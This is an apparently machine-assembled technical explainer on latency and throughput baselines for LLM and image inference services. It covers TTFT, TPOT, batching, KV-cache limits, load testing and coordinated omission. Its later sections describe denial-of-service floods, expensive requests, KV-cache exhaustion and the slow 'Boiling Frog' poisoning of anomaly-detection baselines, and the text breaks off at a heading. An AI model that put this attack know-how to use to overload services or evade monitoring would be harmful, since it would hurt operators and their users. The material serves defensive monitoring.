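# Latency and throughput baselines for detecting attacks on machine learning inference services

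## How an inference service spends its time

An inference service runs a trained machine learning model for its users. A user sends an input over the internet, such as a question for a chatbot or a photograph for an image classifier. The operator's computers run the model on that input and send back the answer. How long this takes depends on the input, the model, the hardware and what other users are requesting at the time.

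Both defenders and attackers use these timings. An operator can use them to detect an attack that overloads the service, either with a flood of ordinary requests or with fewer requests that each demand far more computation than usual. A customer or auditor can use them to look for tampering, such as a cheaper model running in place of the advertised one. An attacker can use them as a side channel, which means learning private information from a system's behavior, here its response time, rather than from its output.

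Large language models (LLMs), which generate text, have especially variable timings. The easiest way to see why is to follow a single request.

### Waiting in the queue and reading the prompt

A request to an LLM first crosses the network to the operator's server, where software splits the prompt into tokens, the short pieces of text, often words or parts of words, that the model reads and writes. The request then waits in a queue until the serving engine, the program that schedules work on the graphics processor (GPU), has room for it. This wait is close to zero on a quiet server, but on an overloaded one it can far exceed the time the GPU needs to produce a first token.

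Once the engine admits the request, the GPU processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer, a phase called prefill. The delay between sending the request and receiving that token is the time to first token (TTFT). It includes time in the queue as well as prefill, so a request can have a long TTFT even when the engine processes it quickly once admitted (Anwar and Keshvadi, 2026, *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving*). When there is no queue, TTFT depends mostly on the length of the prompt, because every extra token adds work to prefill.

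Prefill also takes up memory. For every token, the GPU computes intermediate results, called keys and values, that all later steps need. The engine stores them in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid computing them again. Anwar and Keshvadi calculate that even Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, needs 128 KiB for each token, so a 4,096-token prompt takes up 512 MiB.

### Writing the answer

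The model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. For each new token, the GPU reads the model's weights and the request's whole KV cache from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them. Decode is therefore limited by memory speed, rather than by arithmetic speed as prefill is.

Time per output token (TPOT) is the average delay between successive tokens of one answer, and inter-token latency is a single such delay. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending tokens as the model produces them, so the user notices both time to first token (TTFT), which is how long the screen stays blank, and TPOT, which is how fast the text appears. According to *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026), operators of interactive services typically aim for a TTFT of 0.5 to 2 seconds in chat and under 0.2 seconds for coding and voice, with a TPOT of 50 to 100 milliseconds.

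End-to-end latency is the time from sending the request to receiving the last token. For an answer of n tokens:

end-to-end latency = TTFT + (n − 1) × TPOT

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average TTFT of 0.15 seconds and an average TPOT of 34.78 milliseconds on a server under normal traffic. At those averages, a 300-token answer takes about 10.55 seconds, of which 0.15 seconds is the wait for the first token and 10.40 seconds is the time to generate the other 299. An answer twice as long would take about 21 seconds, while doubling the TTFT would add only 0.15 seconds.

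Output length has the largest effect on total time because each output token requires its own pass through the model, while one pass can read a whole prompt. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) estimates the time per pass for Llama-3.1-8B on an NVIDIA H100 data-center GPU. Each pass takes about 6.68 milliseconds, plus about 0.02 milliseconds for each token processed and a very small amount of time for each token read from the KV cache. At these rates, an otherwise idle server reads a 1,000-token prompt in about 27 milliseconds but needs about 6.8 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer, roughly 250 times as long. Real traffic has the same general pattern, including the year of production requests that Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analyzed in *A Year in LLM Serving*.

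Some operators speed up decode with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in parallel. The large model can then produce several tokens in one pass if it accepts the predictions, so output speed depends on how often the small model is correct. Kong, Shavit and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, found that the speedup usually shrinks as the server gets busier.

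### Sharing the GPU with other requests

A GPU that served one request at a time would waste most of its capacity, because it would load all the model's weights from memory for every token. Serving engines therefore batch many requests into each pass and load the weights once for all of them.

In the simplest form of batching, new requests cannot start until the whole batch finishes, so a user who wants a one-line answer may have to wait for another user's long response. Modern engines use continuous batching. After every pass, the engine releases any request that has just finished and can admit a waiting one in its place. A long request still takes up a slot, but short requests can start and finish while it runs.

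Requests in the same batch still slow each other down, because each additional request makes every pass a little longer and so raises TPOT for the whole batch. Long prompts cause a bigger delay. If the engine processes one in a single uninterrupted pass, every answer in progress stalls until that pass finishes. Many engines reduce the problem with chunked prefill, which splits the prompt into pieces (of 2,048 tokens, for example) and processes one piece per pass alongside the ongoing answers. Even so, a single large prefill can raise TPOT by a factor of 2 to 30, according to Hao AI Lab (2025), a research group that works on LLM serving. The lab prefers to run prefill and decode on separate GPUs and send the KV cache from one to the other, which almost all production-grade serving frameworks now support.

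Memory limits how many requests can share a GPU. In Anwar and Keshvadi's example, an NVIDIA L4 GPU has 24 GB of memory, and the weights of Llama-3.1-8B take roughly 16 GB. That leaves at most 8 GB for the KV cache, enough for 15 requests of 4,096 tokens each. When the cache fills up, new requests have to wait. The engine may also preempt a half-finished request, which means discarding its results, putting it back in the queue, and recomputing them later.

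Prefix caching reduces the memory that requests need. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. The KV cache entries for that text are identical every time, so the engine can store them once and reuse them. If 90% of every prompt in the L4 example were shared, 139 requests would fit instead of 15 (both figures are upper bounds, since the engine also needs some memory). Reuse also lets the engine skip most of prefill, so the first token arrives sooner when a prompt begins with cached text. The time saved is greatest for long prompts, so two prompts of the same length can have very different TTFTs.

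### Measuring many requests at once

Throughput is the amount of work a service completes per second. A service that completes 20 requests per second, each with a 300-token answer, has a throughput of 20 requests or 6,000 output tokens per second. Some papers, such as *Shift Parallelism* (2025), also count prompt tokens. If the prompts average 1,000 tokens, the same service processes 26,000 tokens per second, so a throughput figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts requests, output tokens or all tokens.

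A service can also have high throughput while responding too slowly to many requests. Hao AI Lab popularized a measure for LLMs called goodput, which counts only the requests that meet the service's latency targets. In the lab's example, a service completes 10 requests per second but only 3 of them meet its targets for TTFT and TPOT, so its goodput is 3 requests per second. Operators usually set such targets for a share of requests (say, 90%) because a few slow ones are unavoidable. Goodput is then the highest request rate at which the service still meets its targets. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) calls this capacity.

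Averages have a similar weakness, so engineers report latency in percentiles. Half of all measurements are at or below the median, or p50, and 99% are at or below p99. On the server in the example above, the average TTFT was 0.15 seconds and the p99 was 0.27 seconds. A rising median means that most requests have become slower. When a high percentile rises but the median stays the same, a minority of requests are waiting much longer than the rest. Anwar and Keshvadi saw a gap of this kind when they compared two popular serving engines, vLLM and SGLang, under their default settings. At moderate load the median TTFTs were about the same, but vLLM's 95th percentile was eight times higher. More than half of that gap (on a logarithmic scale) disappeared once both engines used chunked prefill.

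Estimating high percentiles takes a lot of data. Some of Anwar and Keshvadi's test runs contained fewer than 200 requests, and they left out p99 altogether because it would have depended on one or two observations.

### An image classifier for comparison

An image classifier has none of this variation built in. It receives an input of fixed size, applies the same sequence of operations to every picture, and returns an output of fixed size. In *Serving DNNs like Clockwork*, Gujarati, Alzayat and colleagues (2020) ran the classifier ResNet50 11 million times on random inputs, one at a time, on an otherwise idle GPU. The 99.99th percentile latency was within 0.03% of the median, a difference of roughly a microsecond on a run of about 3 milliseconds.

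Latency becomes much less regular when several runs share the GPU. When the same researchers tested this, throughput rose by up to 25%, but tail latency, the latency of the slowest requests, grew a hundredfold. Some vision models also have running times that vary with the input. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes object detectors that propose many candidate boxes and then discard the duplicates, which takes longer when there are more boxes. It also discusses "early-exit" networks, which can stop computing partway through, so some inputs need less computation than others.

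### What happens as load rises

Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, connects latency to the number of requests a service has to handle at once:

requests in progress = arrival rate × average time in the system

The law holds for long-run averages in any system that keeps up with its arrivals. If 20 requests arrive per second, each takes the 10.55 seconds calculated above, and the operator has enough machines to maintain that speed, the service has about 211 requests in progress on average. If users began asking for 600-token answers, that number would rise to about 420 with no change in the arrival rate. Each request in progress also holds memory in a KV cache.

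In practice the speed would not stay the same, because larger batches make every pass slower. Slower passes keep requests in the system for longer, which makes the batches larger still. Kong and colleagues turned this feedback into a formula. They assumed that latency L consists of a fixed part C1 plus a part C2 for each request in progress, and used Little's law to replace the number in progress with the arrival rate r times L. Solving for L gives:

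L = C1 / (1 − r × C2)

The resulting curve is nearly flat at first and then very steep. Latency is about 1.1 times its idle value at 10% of the rate at which the formula breaks down, twice at 50%, five times at 80% and ten times at 90%. Kong and colleagues tested the formula on vLLM with models of many sizes and 16 combinations of prompt and answer length. After rescaling, the measurements fell on the same curve. The main exceptions were mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token and were faster than predicted at low load. The researchers did not test at full saturation, where latency becomes erratic.

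A service loaded beyond its capacity has no stable latency to measure. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling LLM requests, expresses this limit as utilization, the arrival rate divided by the rate at which a machine can serve requests. The queue is stable only while utilization is below 1. The limit applies to each machine separately, so poor routing can overload one machine while others have spare capacity. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) proves that once the expected workload exceeds the capacity of the KV cache, latency grows without bound under any scheduling algorithm.

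A small shortfall in throughput can cause long waits. In one of Anwar and Keshvadi's tests, with chunked prefill on for both engines, SGLang kept pace with incoming requests and vLLM completed 4.4% fewer. vLLM's median TTFT was 12.3 times as long as SGLang's because its backlog grew throughout the test. In the authors' simple queue model, with a shortfall of that size, a request arriving halfway through a ten-minute test waits about 14 seconds, and doubling the length of the test doubles the wait. The model overestimated the measured delays by a factor of 1.6 on average. Even so, TTFT on a nearly full server mostly measures the queue and depends on how long the overload has lasted.

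### Who can measure what

The operator has the most detailed view. vLLM's *Metrics* page explains that the engine records when each request enters the queue, when the engine schedules it, when it produces new tokens and whether the engine preempts it. The operator can use these times to separate waiting, prefill and decode. vLLM's *Production Metrics* page also lists the number of requests running and waiting, the share of the KV cache in use and the number of prompt tokens that came from the prefix cache. However, vLLM's TTFT excludes any network delay, because the clock starts when vLLM begins to split the prompt into tokens.

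A customer starts timing earlier, when the request leaves their own computer, and stops when the first piece of the answer arrives. The customer's TTFT therefore includes network time. Because it is a single number, the customer can't tell from it whether a slow first token was caused by a long queue, a prompt that was no longer in the prefix cache, a bad connection or a different model. The customer may not be able to time individual tokens either, because a service can send several in one chunk. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*, a shared set of definitions for monitoring software, keep client and server measurements separate and define the client ones as the time to the first chunk and the time per output chunk.

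An eavesdropper on the network, such as someone monitoring a shared Wi-Fi connection, cannot read the encrypted prompt or answer but can see the size of each packet and the time between packets. *Whisper Leak* (2025) uses these two measurements to infer the topic of a conversation. A packet can hold several tokens, and *NetEcho* (2025) explains that the eavesdropper must then estimate how many there are before using the packet timing to infer the timing of the model's token generation.

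## What a timing baseline is and how to build one

A timing baseline is a record of how long a service's answers take when nothing is wrong. Since these times depend so much on the request and on how busy the server is, a single number is not enough. A useful baseline is a set of distributions, one for each kind of request under each set of conditions:

baseline = P(timing | prompt length, output length, cached share of the prompt, load, model version, hardware)

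The vertical bar means "given", so a 1,000-token prompt with nothing in the prefix cache has a different baseline from the same prompt with 900 tokens cached, even on the same server. The timing can be TTFT, TPOT or end-to-end latency, and each needs its own baseline.

A baseline differs from a latency target, which is what the operator wants to achieve, such as a TTFT under 2 seconds for 90% of requests. A service that normally responds in 0.2 seconds could become five times slower and still meet that target. A baseline also differs from a benchmark score, which describes a test workload on a test machine and may have little to do with the service's own traffic.

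Operators also often track the average latency of all requests, which changes whenever users ask for something different. The made-up example in the table below uses the average speeds from the previous section (a TTFT of 0.15 seconds and a TPOT of 34.78 milliseconds). At least half of the users want 50-token answers, and the rest want 300-token answers.

| Situation | Share of long answers | Time for a short answer | Time for a long answer | Average of all requests |
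|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20% | 1.85 s | 10.55 s | 3.59 s |
| More long answers, same speed | 50% | 1.85 s | 10.55 s | 6.20 s |
| Fewer long answers, everything 25% slower | 10% | 2.32 s | 13.19 s | 3.40 s |

In the second row, the average rises by 73% although the service works as before. In the third row, every request is slower but the average falls. An operator who compared 50-token answers only with other 50-token answers would interpret both situations correctly.

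Conditioning can hide some attacks, however. A flood of requests raises the load, and the slow answers that follow may be normal for that load. Likewise, a request for an extremely long answer may take as long as such answers usually take. The operator therefore also needs a record of the conditions themselves, such as the usual number of requests per minute and the usual mix of lengths. An overload attack may be visible only in that record, while a change to the model or the serving software is more likely to alter the timing under given conditions.

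### Collecting the measurements

Every timing has to be stored with its conditions. The year-long production trace that Nixon and colleagues analyzed is a good example. It records each request's start and finish times, TTFT, prompt and output token counts, model, and serving instance (the running copy of the model that handled the request). The platform logged the number of cached tokens only in the last two months, so cache hits and misses are hard to tell apart in the first ten months.

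Customers of a hosted service may have less data. Hugging Face's *Analytics and Metrics* describes a dashboard for models the company hosts. The dashboard plots median, p90, p95 and p99 latency, for all copies of a model or for one at a time. These percentiles pool requests of every length, so a customer who wants a proper baseline has to log token counts in their own software.

The measurements can come from live traffic or from probe requests, which are fixed requests sent at intervals only to measure the service. Because the prompt and answer length stay the same, any change in timing must come from the load, the network or the service itself.

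Sending the same prompt every time may not keep a probe constant, because the engine may find the prompt in the prefix cache, depending on how recently the last probe arrived. Nixon and colleagues found that 99% of cache reuse happened within 15 minutes of the previous request, so an hourly probe would usually miss the cache and a probe sent every minute would often hit it. One solution is to send two probes, one that always begins with the same text and one that begins with a new random string each time.

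The sampling settings must stay fixed too. *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks* (Chandrasekar and Kramberger, 2026) reports a test that ran 1,000 requests at two values of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The same hardware produced 6,767 tokens per second at a temperature of 0 and 5,573 at 0.7.

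Probes also produce few measurements. One probe per minute gives 1,440 a day, so a daily p99 depends on roughly the slowest 14. Live traffic supplies far more data and covers the requests people really send, but the operator has to separate the effects of length, caching and load afterward. It makes sense to use both probes and live traffic.

### Warm-up, bins and percentiles

A service that has just started is usually slower than it will be a few minutes later. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) attributes this to empty caches, code that compiles on first use and network connections that open only when needed. The guide recommends discarding the warm-up period or analyzing it separately, and recording how long it was and why. In *LLMRunner*, Upadhyaya and Mishra (2026) ran 30-second tests and ignored the first five seconds of each, when the KV cache was still filling.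 For security purposes, it is better to keep the warm-up timings in a separate baseline, because services restart in normal operation and an operator with no record of what a restart looks like could mistake one for an attack.

The next step is to sort the remaining measurements into bins. Total time should be binned mainly by output length, and TTFT by prompt length and caching. A TTFT baseline doesn't need bins for output length, because the first token arrives before the rest of the answer is generated.

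Prompts in the trace that Nixon and colleagues studied ranged from about 100 to 100,000 tokens, so bins that each cover a doubling or a tenfold increase in length are more practical than bins of equal width. For caching, two bins are enough for many models, because most requests reused either almost none of their prompt or nearly all of it. MiniMax-M2.5, which developers use heavily for coding, was an exception, as many of its requests fell in between.

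The number of bins grows quickly. Six ranges of prompt length, two caching categories and four ranges of load already make 48 bins for TTFT. To have at least ten requests slower than the p99, each bin needs 1,000 measurements. That is 48,000 in total, and more in practice because real traffic is never spread evenly across the bins. For rare kinds of request, the operator may have to merge bins or use the median instead of the p99.

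Chandrasekar and Kramberger propose normalized time per output token (NTPOT), which needs less sorting. It is the end-to-end latency divided by the number of output tokens, so unlike TPOT it includes the queue and prefill. In the example above, NTPOT is about 35 milliseconds for a 300-token answer and 37 for a 50-token one, so the two are easy to compare. They are no longer similar when there is a queue. If TTFT rose to 5 seconds, NTPOT would be 51 milliseconds for a 300-token answer and 531 for a 10-token one. NTPOT is a convenient summary for a dashboard, but a shift toward short answers can still look like a slowdown.

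Within each bin, the operator should keep the median and one or two high percentiles, as *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends, because a few very slow requests can dominate a mean. A histogram, which counts the requests in each narrow range of latency, is also worth storing because histograms from different hours or servers can be added together to estimate overall percentiles. Averaging the separate percentiles generally gives the wrong result.

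### Measuring the latency-load curve

Ordinary traffic may never reach the higher load bins, so the operator has to fill them with a test. Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend starting at a low request rate and raising it in steps until the server is saturated. They call the result a latency profile. (Tests whose purpose is to find the breaking point use the same tools and are the subject of a later section.)

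Upadhyaya and Mishra made such measurements with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on an NVIDIA A40 GPU. With prompts and answers of about 64 tokens each, mean latency rose from about 300 milliseconds at 30 requests per second to about 500 at 120. When they doubled both lengths to about 128 tokens, the curve had a clear knee at 53 requests per second, above which latency climbed steeply from about one second. The system could therefore handle 75 of the shorter requests per second, but the same rate would overload it with the longer ones.

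The two curves are easier to reconcile when load is counted in tokens. The knee at 53 requests per second is about 13,600 prompt and output tokens per second, and the highest rate in the test with shorter requests is about 15,400. Nixon and colleagues also measured load in tokens per second, on production servers. The 90th percentile of TTFT rose sharply once an instance passed a certain token rate, most of all for long prompts, while decode time still depended mainly on answer length. They measured each instance separately, which matters because the load on the busiest instance can be well above the average.

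### Open and closed loops

A test program can send requests in a closed loop or an open loop. In a closed loop, a fixed number of simulated users each send a request, wait for the answer, pause and then send another. In an open loop, the program sends requests on a schedule, whether or not earlier ones have finished. *Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) compared the two on web servers and databases. With the same load on the server, the average response time could be ten or more times as long in the open loop. The difference was still considerable when the closed loop had 1,000 simulated users.

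The reason is that a closed loop slows down together with the server. Upadhyaya and Mishra give its request rate as:

request rate = number of users / (average response time + average pause)

Suppose 100 users each pause for 10 seconds between requests. If answers take 2 seconds, the users send 8.3 requests per second in total. If answers slow to 20 seconds, they send only 3.3. The load drops as the server slows, and the queue can never exceed 100 requests. An open loop would continue to send 8.3 requests per second, and the queue would keep growing.

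The choice between closed-loop and open-loop load affects high percentiles even more than averages. Brooker (2023), in *Open and Closed, Omission and Collapse*, simulated a server that was busy 80% of the time. It normally needed 0.1 milliseconds per request, but one request in a thousand took 10 milliseconds. The p99 was below 1 millisecond with a single closed-loop client and over 25 milliseconds with open-loop arrivals. The server was equally fast in both cases, but in the open loop other requests queued behind each slow one.

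Researchers disagree about which kind of loop suits LLMs. Upadhyaya and Mishra argue for closed loops, because a person using a chatbot reads each answer before writing the next message. Chandrasekar and Kramberger object that a fixed number of simultaneous requests hides the delays that uncontrolled traffic would cause. Schroeder and colleagues had already described a compromise, the partly open system, in which new users keep arriving and each makes a few requests in turn before leaving. This system seems closest to a chatbot with many independent users.

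Much LLM traffic does not come from people reading answers, though. In the trace that Nixon and colleagues studied, roughly half of all repeat requests from the same user to the same model arrived within 0.1 seconds of the previous one, which suggests that software was sending many requests at a time. An attacker also has no reason to wait for a response before sending the next request. A baseline for detecting overload should therefore include open-loop measurements, even if closed-loop tests imitate the chatbot's human users fairly well.

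### Coordinated omission

A closed loop can also corrupt the measurements. Suppose a client is meant to send one probe per second for 1,000 seconds. The service normally answers in 0.1 seconds but freezes for 100 seconds in the middle of the test.

A client that waits for each answer before sending the next probe sends only one during the freeze and records a latency of 100 seconds. Its other 900 measurements are 0.1 seconds, so its p99 is also 0.1 seconds and doesn't reflect the freeze. A client that keeps to the schedule sends 100 probes during the freeze. If the service answers them all as soon as it recovers, their latencies are 100 seconds, 99 seconds, 98 seconds and so on down to 1. A tenth of this client's measurements are therefore slow, and its p95 is 50 seconds and its p99 is 90 seconds.

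This error is called coordinated omission because the missing measurements coincide with the worst moments. *Coordinated Omission* (Tene, 2013), a post on a programmers' forum, illustrates it with a test of logging software. Each test thread made a call about once per millisecond, but ten calls froze for about 536 milliseconds each. Tene calculated that the test had left out about 5,350 slow measurements. Adding them to the thread's 5 million recorded measurements put the 99.95th percentile at 268 milliseconds or more.

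The usual remedy is to time each request from when the client was due to send it, even if the client sent it later. Some software instead fills in the missing measurements afterward. The programmer Martin Thompson pointed out in reply to Tene that this is still optimistic, because the missing requests would have added load to the system and might have made the delay worse. Another participant, Vladimir Sitnikov, noted that no correction is needed if the real service has only one user, who would have waited anyway.

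A recent test of a text classifier appears to show the same effect. In *Scalable AI Inference*, Pham and Gedikli (2026) sent 1,000 requests to several versions of a sentiment-analysis service, intending them to be two seconds apart on average. The original version needed about 2.2 seconds to process one text. If requests had arrived every two seconds and the server had handled them one by one, the queue would have grown throughout the test and the last request would have taken almost three minutes, but the reported p99 was only 4.2 seconds.

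The request rate offers a likely explanation. The original version handled 0.2 requests per second instead of the intended 0.5. A single client that waits 2.7 seconds for an answer (the median in one of the tests) and then pauses for two seconds would send 1 / (2.7 + 2) = 0.21 requests per second. The figures fit a closed loop. If the test used one, the original service would have performed much worse under independent arrivals than its percentiles suggest.

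The computer running the test can add its own delays. Chandrasekar and Kramberger pointed several load-testing tools at a simulated server that responded almost instantly, so any delay had to come from the tool. When set to send 1,000 requests per second, two common tools that run as a single Python process sent only 146 and 443. At that setting, such tools added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of latency. Inference Perf, which Chandrasekar and Kramberger helped develop and which divides the work among many processes, added 0.63 milliseconds. They suggest checking any tool by comparing the time when each request should have left with the time when it did. The p99 of this difference should be under a millisecond.

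### Measuring again after each release

A baseline is valid only for the software that produced it. Pham and Gedikli kept the same model in their service but replaced a convenience library with a more direct one and made some other changes to the serving software. The median latency under steady traffic fell from 2,700 milliseconds to 46. Converting the model to a format designed for fast inference reduced it further, to about 27 milliseconds. Accuracy on 1,000 test texts was 42% for every version.

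The operator should therefore measure again after any change to the model, the serving engine, the drivers, the hardware or the main settings. If possible, the new version should first run on a few machines while the old one continues on the rest. Both then receive similar traffic at the same time of day, so a difference within a bin is probably due to the release. The old baseline is worth keeping, labeled with its version, in case the operator has to return to that version. The changeover also affects the measurements. When Pham and Gedikli restarted their service under continuous traffic, errors and response times rose until the new copy was ready.

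### How far normal traffic moves

Traffic changes even without a new release. Nixon and colleagues published a trace of 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models between April 2025 and April 2026. Over that year, the median output fell from a few hundred tokens to under one hundred, while the median prompt stayed in the thousands. At the speeds in the example above, going from 300-token to 100-token answers would cut the total time from 10.55 seconds to 3.59. An operator still using an average from the previous spring could miss an attack that made every answer nearly three times slower.

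The most popular models also changed: DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated the early months, then newer models such as Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 took over much of their traffic. The number of models in use each day rose from fewer than 100 to a peak of more than 400. Many belonged to individual users and were used only briefly, so there may be little past data for building a baseline for one of them.

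The traffic was bursty throughout. A common measure of burstiness is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the gaps between requests divided by their mean. Requests that arrive independently at a constant average rate have a CV of 1, and requests to most models in the trace had a higher one. Busy periods also tended to follow busy periods, so a short calibration is risky. Even a thousand measurements from one busy hour are a poor guide to a quiet one.

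Changes within a day can be large too. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud platform. Traffic peaked in the afternoon and dropped in the early morning. Across three periods of the day, average prompt length differed by a factor of up to 1.63 and average output length by up to 1.46. For one model, prompts grew by 13% between midnight and the afternoon while outputs shrank by 18%, which would tend to raise TTFT and reduce total time.

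Most of these shifts came from a few large customers, while most customers behaved predictably. When a large customer starts a big batch of work, total traffic may look like a flood, but an operator who keeps separate records for each large customer can see which one is responsible and whether it has done the same before.

In *FineServe*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked at much shorter periods. Using 1.48 billion requests from a global marketplace for AI models, they counted the requests in each second and compared every five-minute window with the next. One of their measures was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Another, the Wasserstein distance, measures how far the values in one window would have to move to match those in the next. By both measures, the counts shifted most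 for small models (under 10 billion parameters) and least for large mixture-of-experts models. Part of this difference may reflect volume, since the counts for a model that receives few requests have little room to vary from second to second.

The same study found that the busiest 5% of seconds carried at least 9.5% of an hour's requests, and up to 15–18% for some groups of models. Unlike the other two studies, it found no pronounced daily cycle in the number of requests, probably because the marketplace has customers around the world. An operator should check whether a service has a daily cycle before building one into the baseline.

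All three studies mainly describe changes in what users send. A conditional baseline can handle many of these changes because a request for a short answer goes into the bin for short answers, however common such requests become. The baseline doesn't cover conditions absent from the calibration data, such as prompts longer than any recorded there.

### Contaminated baselines

Everything so far assumes that the service was healthy during calibration. If an attack is already under way, its effects become part of the baseline and the operator will treat them as normal. If the operator keeps updating the baseline with recent data, an attacker who arrives later can also shift it by increasing the attack slowly.

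Researchers studied this problem in network security long before LLMs. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tested a detector that learned a backbone network's normal traffic from one week of data and looked for anomalies in the next. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that summarizes many related measurements by a few main patterns of variation. In the experiment, an attacker added junk traffic during the training week to prepare for a denial-of-service attack the week after.

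Without the junk traffic, the detector missed 4% of attacks. Adding 4% to the average traffic on the links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The slow version, which the researchers called the Boiling Frog strategy, was more effective. The attacker increased the traffic by 5% each week, and after three weeks the detector had a 50% chance of missing an attack.

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), the best-known paper from this work, also presented a defense. It replaced ordinary PCA with a robust version that a minority of extreme values cannot easily distort. A timing baseline can do the equivalent by using medians and other percentiles instead of means and standard deviations. This helps against occasional extreme values, but a median still moves if an attack slows most requests for most of the calibration period.

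These experiments concerned traffic volumes, not response times, so the percentages do not carry over to an inference service, but the mechanism does. Suppose an operator raises an alarm when the median TTFT in a bin is 20% above the baseline, and replaces the baseline every week with the previous week's data. An attacker who makes the service 5% slower each week never triggers the alarm, and after 15 weeks the TTFT has doubled. If the operator had kept the original baseline, the alarm would have gone off in the fourth week.

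The record still needs updating, because ordinary traffic changes a lot in a year. A reasonable compromise is to update its two parts at different speeds. The expected mix of requests can follow recent traffic fairly closely. The expected timing for a given bin should stay fixed until there is a known reason to change it, such as a new release. The operator should compare new data with that fixed reference as well as with last week's data.

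The operator can also measure the reference timings on a separate machine that runs the same software but receives only test requests, so customers, including malicious ones, cannot influence those measurements through their traffic. But a separate machine cannot show what normal traffic looks like, so attackers can still slowly manipulate the expected mix of requests.

External limits can help keep an attacker from shifting the baseline. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* examines a detector that keeps a running average of recent observations and flags anything too far from it. An unconstrained attacker can drag that average away from its starting point, but the right external constraints, such as a cap on the attacker's share of the traffic, can make this arbitrarily difficult. For an inference service, a cap on how many tokens each customer may use per minute has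 a similar effect, since it limits how far any one account can move the baseline.

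## How floods and expensive requests change latency and throughput

A denial-of-service attack uses up a resource that all of a service's users share, until the service is too slow to use or stops working. On an inference service, that resource may be GPU time or KV cache space. An attacker can also run up the owner's bill while the service keeps running normally.

A flood sends more requests than the service can handle, although each one may look ordinary. An expensive request makes the model do far more work than usual, so a few of them can take as much GPU time as a flood. An attack on shared memory fills the KV cache, which stops other requests from starting even if the GPU has computing power to spare. Denial of wallet runs up the victim's bill without slowing the service. These attacks overlap, because a long answer takes GPU time and memory and somebody has to pay for it, but they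 affect timing in different ways:

| Attack | TTFT | TPOT | Queue | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Keeps rising while arrivals exceed capacity | Rises until the batch is full, then levels off | Grows steadily | Stays at its maximum, but goodput collapses |
| Expensive requests, one at a time | Rises sharply | No change | Long | Fewer requests per second |
| Expensive requests, continuous batching, free memory | Barely changes | Rises slightly | Short | Fewer requests per second, similar tokens per second |
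| Full KV cache | Can rise several hundredfold | Rises severalfold, with long pauses | Grows while memory is full | Falls, because the engine repeats work |
| Denial of wallet | Little or no change | Little or no change | Short | Rises along with the bill |

### Floods

Suppose a service can complete 20 requests per second and its users send 15. An attacker sends another 15 per second, so the queue grows by 10 requests per second. After four seconds, 40 requests are queued and a new request waits two seconds. After a minute, 600 are queued and the wait is 30 seconds.

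Throughput is 20 requests per second the whole time, the same as on a healthy server at full load. But half of the completed requests come from the attacker, so users get 10 answers per second instead of 15. If the service's target is a TTFT under 2 seconds, every request that arrives after the first four seconds misses it, and goodput drops to zero.

The delay also outlasts the attack. When the flood stops after a minute, the server still has 600 requests waiting and only 5 requests per second of spare capacity to clear them. Response times therefore stay above normal for another two minutes, or longer if some users give up and try again.

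During a flood, TPOT rises less than TTFT. The engine limits how many requests it processes at once, so each pass gets slower only until the batch is full. The remaining requests wait in the queue, which delays first tokens but doesn't slow answers already in progress.

An image classifier does the same amount of work for every picture, so an attacker who wants to overload it has to send a lot of them. An LLM's running time depends on the request, so an attacker can also overload it with fewer requests that each take a long time to run.

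### How a few long requests block a simple queue

The effect of long requests is easiest to calculate for a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. If requests arrive independently at a constant average rate, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives the average time in the queue:

mean wait = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − ρ))

Here λ is the arrival rate, S is the time the server needs for one request, and E[S²] is the average of S². Utilization, ρ, is λ times the average of S.

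With 0.5 arrivals per second and one second of work per request, utilization is 50% and the mean wait is 0.5 seconds. The table shows what happens if some of these requests take 30 seconds instead.

| Share of 30-second requests | Utilization | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0.5 s |
| 1% | 64.5% | 7.0 s |
| 2% | 79% | 22.6 s |
| 3% | 93.5% | 107.6 s |

When 1% of requests are long, one arrives every 200 seconds on average, and the mean wait is 14 times as long as before. Above about 3.4%, work arrives faster than the server can process it.

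The extra work explains only a small part of the increase in mean wait. If the attacker raised utilization to 64.5% with additional one-second requests, the mean wait would be about 0.9 seconds. The rest comes from the squared term in the formula, which counts a 30-second request 900 times as much as a one-second request. About 15 other requests arrive while the server works on the long one. The server then needs roughly another 30 seconds to clear them, because new requests keep arriving at half the rate it can handle.

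### From sponge examples to ThinkTrap

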